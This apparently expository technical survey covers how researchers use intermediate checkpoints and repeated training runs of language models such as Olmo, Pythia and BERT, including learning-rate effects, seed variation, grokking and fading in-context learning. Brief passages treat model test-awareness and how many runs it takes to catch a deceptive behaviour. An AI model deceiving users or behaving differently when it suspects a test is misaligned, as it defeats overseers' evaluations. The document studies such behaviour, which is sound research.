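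Others have also released checkpoints for Olmo 3's post-training. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* contains 20 checkpoints from a rerun of SFT on the 7B model, spaced more closely near the start. Its makers used another language model as a judge to compare the rerun with Ai2's official SFT model. *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is a Hugging Face collection with checkpoints every 25 steps for the first 100 SFT steps of the 32B model. Its makers kept Ai2's data order and built the collection to study when the model starts to say that it may be in a test.

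A rerun, which trains a new model with the same recipe, can show when a change typically happens, but the original model may have changed at a different step. A match at the end of the run is weak evidence that the two models developed the same way, since models with similar scores can behave quite differently on individual inputs. The three shared checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B are more useful because they let researchers measure how far the two runs had diverged during training.

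### A checkpoint is not a finished smaller model

Suppose a developer trains a model on 160 billion tokens and saves a checkpoint after 40 billion. If that checkpoint were equivalent to a model whose full training run was 40 billion tokens, one long run would show how performance grows with the amount of data.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *EvoLM*. They trained separate models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. They first measured accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, then gave all four models the same short round of SFT on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

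| Model | Multiple choice | MATH Level 1, one attempt / any of 16 | MATH Level 2, one attempt / any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43% | 2.75% / 17.85% | 3.36% / 15.10% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07% | 2.52% / 11.44% | 1.90% / 12.64% |
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38% | 2.97% / 17.96% | 3.36% / 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06% | 1.37% / 9.38% | 2.68% / 8.72% |

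The checkpoints trail the complete runs on every measure, but by widely varying amounts. In multiple choice, the gap is less than half a point. In maths, the single-attempt scores are too low to show much. The MATH test set has 437 Level 1 problems, so the scores at 20 billion tokens amount to 12 correct answers for the complete run and 11 for the checkpoint. The results for 16 attempts are more convincing, because at 40 billion tokens the checkpoint solved only about half as many Level 1 problems as the model from the complete run.

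The maths results also show how checkpoints can suggest a change that may not be real. On the 16-attempt measure, the 40-billion-token checkpoint did worse than the 20-billion-token one on both levels, while the complete runs barely differed. Someone with only the long run might conclude that further pretraining had made the model harder to teach maths, which the complete runs don't support. But each row comes from one run, so the drop could partly reflect chance differences between runs or between rounds of SFT.

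Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the learning rate, which was still high when the checkpoints were saved, and to the data repetition that the smaller runs had completed. They warn against using such checkpoints in place of fully trained smaller models.

### Why lowering the learning rate improves a model

A simple calculation shows how a falling learning rate can improve a model that is learning almost nothing new. Take a model with one weight, θ, and a loss of ½hθ², which is lowest when θ is zero. The number h says how sharply the loss curves. The true slope at θ is hθ, but each batch of data gives that slope plus a random error ε, with an average of zero and variance σ². With a learning rate of η, each training step is

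θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(hθₜ + εₜ) = (1 − ηh)θₜ − ηεₜ

The factor (1 − ηh) pulls the weight towards zero, while the error knocks it away again. If training continues for long enough at a constant learning rate, the two effects balance. The variance of θ, written V, then stays the same from one step to the next:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ² / [h(2 − ηh)]

The average loss above the minimum is ½hV, so

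excess loss = ησ² / [2(2 − ηh)] ≈ ησ²/4 when ηh is small

The weight never settles at the minimum, however long training continues. The remaining excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. This approximation doesn't depend on the curvature h, so it applies about equally to weights that affect the loss strongly and to those that affect it weakly.

Adding a second weight shows why this improvement doesn't require the model to learn anything new. The first weight has a curvature of 1 and has reached its balance. The second has a curvature of 0.001 and is still far from its best value, so it represents something the model has yet to learn. With σ² = 1, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the first weight's excess loss from about 0.026 to 0.0025, and 500 steps are more than enough for it to settle. During those steps, the second weight covers only about 0.5% of its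 remaining distance, so the model has learned almost nothing new even though it scores better.

Averaging has a similar effect. If two independent runs have each reached this balance, the average of their weights has half the variance, and therefore half the excess loss. This may partly explain why Ai2's averaged midtraining model beat both runs that went into it.

The loss of a real language model is more complicated than a simple bowl, and the random errors change as the model learns. The calculation also does not explain why the gap Qi and colleagues measured was so much larger after SFT. If a checkpoint differed from a finished model only by noise, further training that ended at a low learning rate should have removed much of that noise. Checkpoints taken at a high learning rate may respond differently to fine-tuning, or the two kinds of run may have learned different things.

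Still, the effect is a reason for caution with every release in the table. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 32B with a learning rate that rose to 6 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at about 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. Halfway through the planned schedule, the rate was about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times its final value. In the simple model, a checkpoint from that point would have about five times as much excess loss from noise as one from the end of pretraining.

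In OLMo 2, the learning rate made its final drop, to zero, during midtraining, when the training data also changed. If a skill improves over that stage, the new data may have taught it, or the lower learning rate may have made an existing skill more reliable. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after midtraining cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Outputs can lag behind learning

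Very early checkpoints have another weakness. A language model processes a prompt into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and then converts that into a score for every word it might write next. The score for a word v is

ℓᵥ = h · wᵥ

where h now stands for the hidden state and wᵥ for a list of weights belonging to that word. The table of all these word weights is called the readout. Training changes the readout as well as the hidden states, so a model can fail a test because its readout is immature, even though the hidden state already contains the answer.

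*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this in Pythia. After 1,000 steps, Pythia 1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers kept the hidden state but replaced the readout with the final checkpoint's, the correct "are" became more likely. They also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states, which could identify whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own outputs reflected it. The readout reorganized between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training.

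When a model starts giving correct answers depends partly on how fast its readout learns, which has little to do with what the model ends up knowing. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in this setting. A faster readout brought out the correct answers earlier but had little effect on the final loss. If two developers chose different settings, comparing their early checkpoints could suggest that one model learned grammar sooner when it had only begun to express it sooner. Each model had 31 million weights and was trained only once, so the size of the delay in a large model remains uncertain.

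A model acquired the information needed for a correct output by the first checkpoint that produces one, and possibly earlier. Success at an intermediate checkpoint is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a model reliably gives a dangerous answer halfway through pretraining, it has the capability at that point, whatever the learning rate. A model that fails may lack the capability, or its weights may be too noisy or its readout too immature to show it.

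### Comparisons that still work

The most reliable way to separate the effect of data from that of the learning rate is to start several runs from the same checkpoint, lower the learning rate in the same way in each, and change only the data. Ettinger and colleagues did this routinely in short trials called microanneals. In one, they trained on 5 billion tokens of either web text alone or web text with added reasoning examples. Adding the examples raised the score on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 18.4% to 26.8%, and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 55.2% to 53.7%.

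Ai2 also published three longer branches of this kind for Olmo 3 7B. All start from a checkpoint trained on 2 trillion tokens, and each continues for 100 billion more. The branch that emphasized question answering and left out maths, code and reasoning scored 27.5 on a group of maths tests. The branch that emphasized those subjects scored 60.8, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, where the first branch scored 78.1. There was only one run of each, so chance could account for some of the difference. But the 33-point gap in maths is far too large to blame on the seed, since the two midtraining runs of the 32-billion-weight model, which differed only in their seeds, ended 1.3 points apart in maths.

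The same approach could show when a model acquired a skill. A researcher could take a series of checkpoints, train each one briefly on the same data while lowering the learning rate to zero, and test the results. This would remove much of the noise and make the checkpoints easier to compare. The extra training would add a little knowledge to each, so the data should not teach the skill being tested. At 5 billion tokens per checkpoint, each run would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

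Pythia's exact data order also let Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues rerun the last 7% and the last 21% of training from intermediate checkpoints, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on the benchmark they had targeted. They could compare the result with the original ending of the same run, which gives much stronger evidence of a causal effect than only watching bias change from one checkpoint to the next.

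Researchers have to control more settings for later training stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares a treated and a control version of OLMo 2 1B after midtraining and through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. It used Ai2's own post-training scripts, and for RLVR it changed only names, file locations and other housekeeping options in the original commands. But the treated model's second RLVR round ran on 80 GB GPUs, while all the other RLVR rounds ran on 40 GB GPUs. The hardware difference is probably harmless, but only repeated runs could rule out an effect.

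Training a separate model to completion on each amount of data avoids the learning-rate problem. The EvoLM suite contains more than 100 models, all trained with full schedules. Among those with a billion weights, average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks rose from about 46% after 20 billion tokens to 52% after 80 billion, then by less than a point more after 160 billion. This curve is a sound guide to the effect of more data, but none of these models is an earlier state of another, so it doesn't show how a single model changed during training. Separate runs also take more compute. Training models on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens takes 630 billion tokens in all, nearly twice as many as one long run with checkpoints.

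## Would a second training run produce the same model?

Even a full set of intermediate checkpoints comes from only one seed. Researchers who have repeated training runs with other seeds usually get similar average scores, but the models often answer individual questions differently, and occasionally a run goes badly wrong.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (new examples from the same source as the training data) but differ in other ways. A test on held-out data can't separate these models, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed decides which one the developer gets.

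A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts a number y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that x₁, x₂ and y happen to be equal in every training example. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly. Since the two inputs always match, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays as it was at the start. If the weights begin at a and b, training ends at

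w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2 and w₂ = (1 − a + b)/2

If one seed starts the weights at 0.3 and −0.1, training moves them to 0.7 and 0.3. If another starts them at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models are perfect on held-out data, where x₁ and x₂ are still equal. But if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first model predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.2, and longer training would not bring them closer.

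D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They used "stress tests", which go beyond ordinary held-out data, to compare models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed. Some of these tests compare performance across groups of people. Others use altered inputs, such as noisy images, or change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. In every application, models with equivalent scores on ordinary held-out data behaved differently on the stress tests.

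Retraining can also help explain a failure. One classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so we would expect retrained copies to rely on it too. If the copies fail in different ways instead, the training data probably allowed several solutions, and the seed determined which one each copy learned. Someone with a single released model can see the failure but can't make this comparison.

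### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT, an older Google language model, appears in thousands of research papers, most of which used the same few released checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", a particular finished model, from the "procedure" that produced it. An experiment on one checkpoint supports conclusions about the artifact, but researchers often want conclusions about the procedure. The team therefore trained 25 new copies of BERT with different random seeds.

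On most tasks, the original BERT scored between the worst and the best of the new models. But it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions, and did worse than them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. If the original were another run of the same recipe, it would have about an 8% chance of coming first or last among the 26 models on any given task, so one such result in ten tasks would be unremarkable. But the recipes differed slightly. The exact original data was unavailable, the new runs used longer passages of text from the start, and the team could not fully reproduce the original model. Sellam and colleagues think chance and the recipe changes may both have contributed.

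They also developed a statistical method for small numbers of runs, the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws a random sample from the trained models, with repeats allowed, and a separate random sample from the test questions, then recalculates the average score. Doing this many times shows how much the average could vary by chance. Roughly,

variance of the average score ≈ σ²(seeds)/number of seeds + σ²(questions)/number of questions

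where each σ² is the variance from that source. A longer test shrinks only the second term. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that a model gets 80% on a test of 10,000 questions, which adds a sampling error of 0.4 points. With one run, the total error is about 1.08 points, and even an endless test would only reduce it to 1. Five runs on the original test would reduce it to about 0.6.

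Researchers can test a change to a recipe more precisely by training with and without it on each seed and comparing the two results, because much of the random variation between seeds then cancels out. If each version's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, compared with 1.4 if they were uncorrelated. In a case study of gender bias, Sellam and colleagues used the Multi-Bootstrap to measure effects that a single checkpoint might not have revealed.

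### Ten seeds at five sizes

Most current language models write text from beginning to end, rather than filling in missing words as BERT does. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated training for models of this type. They trained 45 new Pythia models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). With the existing run, each size had ten seeds. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, so the results can't show which mattered more.

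Average accuracy at each model size varied little between seeds, except for two runs at the largest size. The evidence for this stability comes from four of the eight multiple-choice tasks, because every model did about as well as guessing on the other four.

To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

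Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The team compared each new seed with the original run. Kappa settled at about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended.

If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, pₑ is 0.25. A kappa of 0.5 then means that pₒ is 0.625, so the models give different answers to 37.5% of the questions. The table shows invented results for two such models on 1,000 questions.

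| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 400 | 120 |
| **Model A wrong** | 120 | 360, including 225 with the same wrong answer |

Both models score 52%, which is about what Pythia 410M scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. They agree on 625 of the 1,000 answers, so kappa is 0.5. On 240 questions only one of them is right, but these cancel out in the average. If a coin toss decided which model got each of those 240 right, their totals would typically differ by only √240, or about 15 questions (1.5 percentage points). Accuracy can therefore be stable across training runs even when kappa is only 0.5.

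The disagreement may be smaller in stronger models. Small models often choose between options to which they assign nearly equal probability, so a slight difference in the weights can flip the answer. Stronger models also have less room to disagree, since two models that each get 95% of the same questions right must agree on at least 90% of them. High agreement doesn't always reflect shared knowledge, though. In the PolyPythias, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were barely doing better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong default answers.

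The measurements can also vary more than the models do. Scores on gender-bias tests differed widely between seeds, but the team attributes this to unreliable tests, some of them small or badly written, rather than real differences in bias. Retesting each model with reworded questions would help distinguish the two causes.

### Shared phases and two failed runs

The models also went through similar phases. At every size, they started to do better than guessing around step 1,000. Measures of the grammatical and other linguistic information in their activations had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, although the smaller models' accuracy later fell somewhat.

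To compare the timing more closely, van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics about the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread. They then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for finding distinct stages in a sequence, to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. The table shows the average step at which the models moved from each state to the next and how much that step varied between seeds, excluding the two failed runs.

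| Weights | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

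At the four smaller sizes, the timing varies by at most a few thousand steps in a run of 143,000. At 410 million weights, the timing of the first three changes varies by more than 20,000 steps. One run of a small Pythia model is therefore a fair guide to when these changes happen in other runs at that size, but the timing is much less regular in the largest models in the series.

The two failed runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Their weights looked unusual long before their scores got worse. Both runs entered one state early and later fell back to a previous one, which none of the other runs did. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%. If one of these seeds had been the original Pythia 410M, researchers would have spent two years studying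 an unusual model without other runs to compare it with.

### Larger models

There is less evidence for larger models, because few groups can afford to repeat the training. Van der Wal and colleagues report that in 2024 Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a Meta design with 7 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens each. Van der Wal's team cites the work as evidence that small random variations can lead to substantially different results. Madaan's team analysed 21 intermediate checkpoints but did not publish them, so outsiders can't check how other behaviours varied.

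A more recent experiment shows that the answer can depend on the measurement. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied a warm-up stage in which a model trains on artificial sequences, mostly strings of matched brackets, before any ordinary text. Earlier researchers had suggested this helps because the model learns something like grammar. The team trained 3-billion-weight models on 21 billion tokens with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each. The table shows the effect of the warm-up for each seed, averaged over checkpoints from the second half of training.

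| Effect of the warm-up | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, average | +1.9 points | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test, overall | −0.3 points | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Grammar test, quantifiers only | −8.7 points | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| Error when a word list is repeated (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

Three seeds are enough to show that the warm-up improves the general benchmarks in this setting. If seeds are the only source of error, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 1.5 to 2.1 points. The same calculation for the overall grammar score gives an interval from −1.3 to +1.8, so the effect could be good or bad. A researcher who ran only seed 3 might have reported that the warm-up improved grammar, and one who ran only seed 1 might have reported that it did slight harm.

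The change of sign may not be due to the seed alone. Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared the effect at the last checkpoint with the average over the second half of training, for 12 combinations of model size and training data. The two had opposite signs in six of the 12 cases on the grammar test and in none on the general benchmarks. The grammar score was therefore unstable even within a single run. The team had the resources to repeat only one combination with new seeds, so most of the study's other results rest on one run each.

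### Near the point where an ability appears

Random seeds may matter most when a model is on the verge of acquiring an ability. Zhao and colleagues (2024), cited in a position paper by Biderman and colleagues, found that random variation near such thresholds leads to clusters of models that generalize in different ways.

A simple calculation shows why the spread should be largest there. Suppose an ability arrives suddenly and raises a model's score from 10% to 90%, but the step at which it arrives depends on the seed. If a share p of seeds have acquired it by the end of training, the standard deviation of their final scores is

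80 × √(p(1 − p)) percentage points

The standard deviation of scores across seeds is about 11 points when 2% or 98% of seeds have the ability, and 40 points when half of them do. In the latter case, the average score is 50% but no model scores close to that, so researchers should report the results of individual runs as well as the average.

As with the text classifiers in Saphra's essay, some seeds may be slower, while others may have reached a different solution. Biderman and colleagues also cite studies linking such clusters to separate regions of the space of possible weights and to different internal mechanisms, which suggests that slowness is not the full explanation.

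The same problem affects research on models' internals. Biderman and colleagues report that the layers most responsible for distinguishing a word's different senses vary from seed to seed. A researcher who averages over seeds treats such details as noise. That makes sense for studying the training recipe, but someone who wants to fix or monitor one released model needs that model's details.

### How many runs are enough?

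Some behaviours are present in one model and absent from another, and studying them takes many runs. Suppose 20% of seeds produce a model that deceives its users in some test. A single run has a 0.8 probability of missing the behaviour, and n independent runs have a 0.8ⁿ probability of all missing it. This is about 0.11 for ten runs, and it takes 14 runs to bring it below 0.05.

The same reasoning works backwards. If a behaviour occurs at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that zero cases would leave plausible:

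p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs | Chance of missing a behaviour that 20% of seeds develop | Highest plausible rate after zero cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 11% |

Even if ten training runs all lack the behaviour, the recipe could still produce it about a quarter of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without the behaviour. A single model that has the behaviour is equally weak evidence of how common it is, since it rules out only rates below about 5%.

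Comparing two recipes is even harder. Suppose a developer sees the behaviour in two of ten runs, changes the training data, and then sees it in none of ten more. This is weak evidence that the change worked, because even if it had no effect, two cases among the twenty runs would both fall in the first ten 24% of the time.

These figures assume that the developer tests every run, reports all the results, and uses a test that reliably detects the behaviour. A continuous measure, such as how often each model shows the behaviour, can need far fewer runs if it varies little between seeds, as the general benchmarks did in the warm-up experiment.

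### The cost, and whether small models can stand in

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues considered training several seeds of each Pythia model and decided against it. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing and thought that one copy of each model would be more useful. Frontier developers train far larger models than Pythia's, so even a second full run could be hard for them to justify.

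The largest models account for most of that computing. Pythia 12B took 72,300 GPU-hours to train and Pythia 410M took 2,540, so 25 seeds of the smaller model would need less computing than one run of the larger. Shorter runs also need less computing. Each 3-billion-weight model in the warm-up experiment took about 1,100 GPU-hours because the team stopped training after 21 billion tokens.

Some evidence suggests that small models can stand in for larger ones. In the PolyPythias, three measures of how models represent linguistic information developed similarly at all five sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly even if they differ in important details. Van der Wal and colleagues also used training states identified in smaller models to explain the final scores of the ten 410M runs. States from the 31M, 70M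 and 160M models accounted for at least 96% of the variation, but states from the 14M models accounted for only 18%. The high figures mainly reflect the difference between two failed runs and eight normal ones. Reliable prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so stopping a bad run at that point would save only 16% of its training.

Researchers who study only small models can miss training failures that occur at larger sizes. Two of the 10 runs at 410 million weights failed, but none of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes did. If size made no difference, both failures would have fallen at 410 million weights only about 4% of the time. Researchers also can't use small models to study how seeds affect abilities that those models never acquire. Half of the tasks in the PolyPythias were too hard for every model, and a model must be able to reason in writing before it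 can remark that it may be under test.

For behaviours that appear after pretraining, a developer can repeat only the later stages, starting from the same base model. This takes much less time than repeating everything, as the training times for Olmo 3 show. Such repeats measure the variation that post-training adds, but not any effect of the pretraining seed, because they all share one base model.

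## What appears and disappears during training?

Training runs with different seeds go through similar phases, so researchers can guess parts of a model's training history without seeing it. But some abilities and habits appear and then fade, and the final checkpoint may show no sign of them.

### Skills arrive in a similar order

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked the performance of ten models on 91 simple text tasks during training. The models came from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families and had 410 million to 13 billion weights. Some tasks needed a single operation, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained several, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and, for each task, recorded the first checkpoint that got more than 80% of it right.

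Copying text and simple questions about who a passage refers to came early in every model. Changes between upper and lower case followed, then word forms such as plurals, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. To compare two models, the team ranked the tasks by when each model first passed them and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's rank in one model and its rank in the other. The correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.81 over 91 tasks means that a task typically sits about 16 places higher or lower in one model's order than in the other's, compared with 37 places if the orders were unrelated. The order is therefore a fair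 guide to whether a skill comes early or late, but not to which of two neighbouring skills came first.

In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task appeared no earlier than the operations it combined. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. The 54 include ties, which must be common when 91 tasks share about 20 checkpoints. In some of those ties, the chained task may have appeared first, but between two checkpoints.

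The regularity also depends on what counts as learning a task. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. If that fraction is nine-tenths, a model whose best score is 10% counts as having learned the task at 9%, even though it still can't do it. Both definitions also record only the first success, not whether the model later lost the skill.

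A model can develop harmful tendencies at the same time as useful skills. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the PolyPythias learned grammatical gender agreement between about steps 100 and 1,000, and over the same period suddenly developed a strong preference for words that refer to men.

Information inside a model can also build up steadily. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. One true statement named the branch of the US military a person had served in, and its false version named a different branch. The error in the table is 1 minus the AUC, so an error of 0.111 means the probe would put a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order 11.1% of the time.

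| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | Not tested |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final model after post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

The rise from 0.105 to 0.111 during the long-context stage is too small to conclude much from. The general fall shows that true and false statements became easier to tell apart from the activations, not that the model's own answers became more truthful.

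### Grokking: memorising first, generalising later

Sometimes a network's test score stays near zero long after the network has learned its training examples perfectly, then rises quickly to 100%. Researchers call this grokking. The standard example is a small network that learns addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible questions and is tested on the rest. In a run described in *ExPLAIND* (2025), training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, while test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

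*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) divides a longer run into three phases. The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built a general method that represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies. It then discarded the memorised answers between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Training and test loss both stayed flat throughout the second phase, so ordinary tests would not have revealed that the network was changing.

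The researchers could see the hidden progress because they had already worked out which frequencies the finished network used. They measured the loss at earlier points in training, first with those frequencies removed and then with only those frequencies kept. During the second phase, the first loss rose and the second fell. The researchers needed the final network to identify the frequencies, and the earlier checkpoints to find out when the network had learned to use them.

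The last phase depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a simple version, a weight w changes according to

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − η(∂L/∂w)

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the decay and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the training loss. While the network relies on a memorised answer, the second term keeps restoring the weights that store it. Once the general method gets the training examples right, that term nearly vanishes for those weights and only the shrinking remains. If ηλ is 0.001, they halve about every 693 steps and fall below 1% of their original size after about 4,600.

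Someone with only the final network would find the general method and might assume the network learned it directly. It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models, because the small networks trained for thousands of passes over their data and Pythia trained for about one.

### Learning from context can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a change in the opposite direction, from a flexible method to a fixed one. The flexible method was in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of nine images of handwritten characters. The first eight were labelled, and the network had to label the ninth. Three of the eight showed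 the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

To find out which method the network was using, the team gave it sequences in which two characters were labelled 0 and 1 at random each time. Memorised labels were useless, and guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy on these sequences rose well above half and then fell back, while the training loss kept falling. Over the same period, memorisation slowly improved on a second test, in which the context contained no matching character. In-context learning faded at every network depth the team tried, and in every case where it appeared on data built from a language model's word representations.

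An earlier study of the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. An ability that looks permanent at the last checkpoint might therefore disappear with more training.

The network may also have replaced in-context learning with something more complicated than plain memorisation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a later reproduction in which the network developed a mixed strategy, combining memorised pairings with the labels in the context. In-context learning and the mixed strategy coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, with the balance shifting towards the mixed strategy. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a simple theoretical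 model in which in-context learning also appears and then fades, so the effect doesn't depend on peculiarities of handwriting data.

None of these experiments shows that large language models lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues found that the decline came later when there were more characters to learn, or when some were common and others rare. Natural language has both properties, which they suggest may be why nobody had documented the effect in large models.

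### Small Pythia models get worse late in training

The best evidence of a late decline in ordinary pretraining comes from the PolyPythias. Between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except 410 million weights, and the smallest models lost the most. Van der Wal and colleagues had ten seeds at each size and plotted the median, so a single unlucky run can't explain the drop.

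They connect it with "saturation", which earlier researchers had described in small models. A model calculates its scores for all possible next words from a single hidden state. If that state contains d numbers, the scores for the whole vocabulary can vary in only d independent ways. A small model must therefore set tens of thousands of scores using a few hundred numbers, and the trade-offs that reduce its average error may worsen answers it previously got right. This explanation is consistent with the largest models being unaffected, but van der Wal and colleagues did not test it directly.

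Some earlier checkpoints of the 14-million-weight model perform better than the final one. A researcher who had only the final checkpoint might wrongly conclude that such a small network could never do better.

### More pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

A model can keep improving on every ordinary test while becoming a worse starting point for further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls this catastrophic overtraining. The researchers fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were better on every task tested. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its overall results had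 dropped to the level of the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion. These results were averaged over three fine-tuning runs. The researchers saw no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. In the one-weight model used earlier, the loss is ½hθ², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. Moving the weight from its best value by a random amount with variance s² adds ½hs² to the loss on average. Suppose a model's loss falls from 2.50 to 2.44 and then 2.41 as pretraining continues, while h rises from 2 to 5 and then 12. If fine-tuning changes the weight with s² = 0.02, the loss after fine-tuning is 2.52, then 2.49, then 2.53, so the fine-tuned model is best in the middle even though the base model improves throughout.

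Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. They therefore also trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive to random noise in the weights and to fine-tuning.

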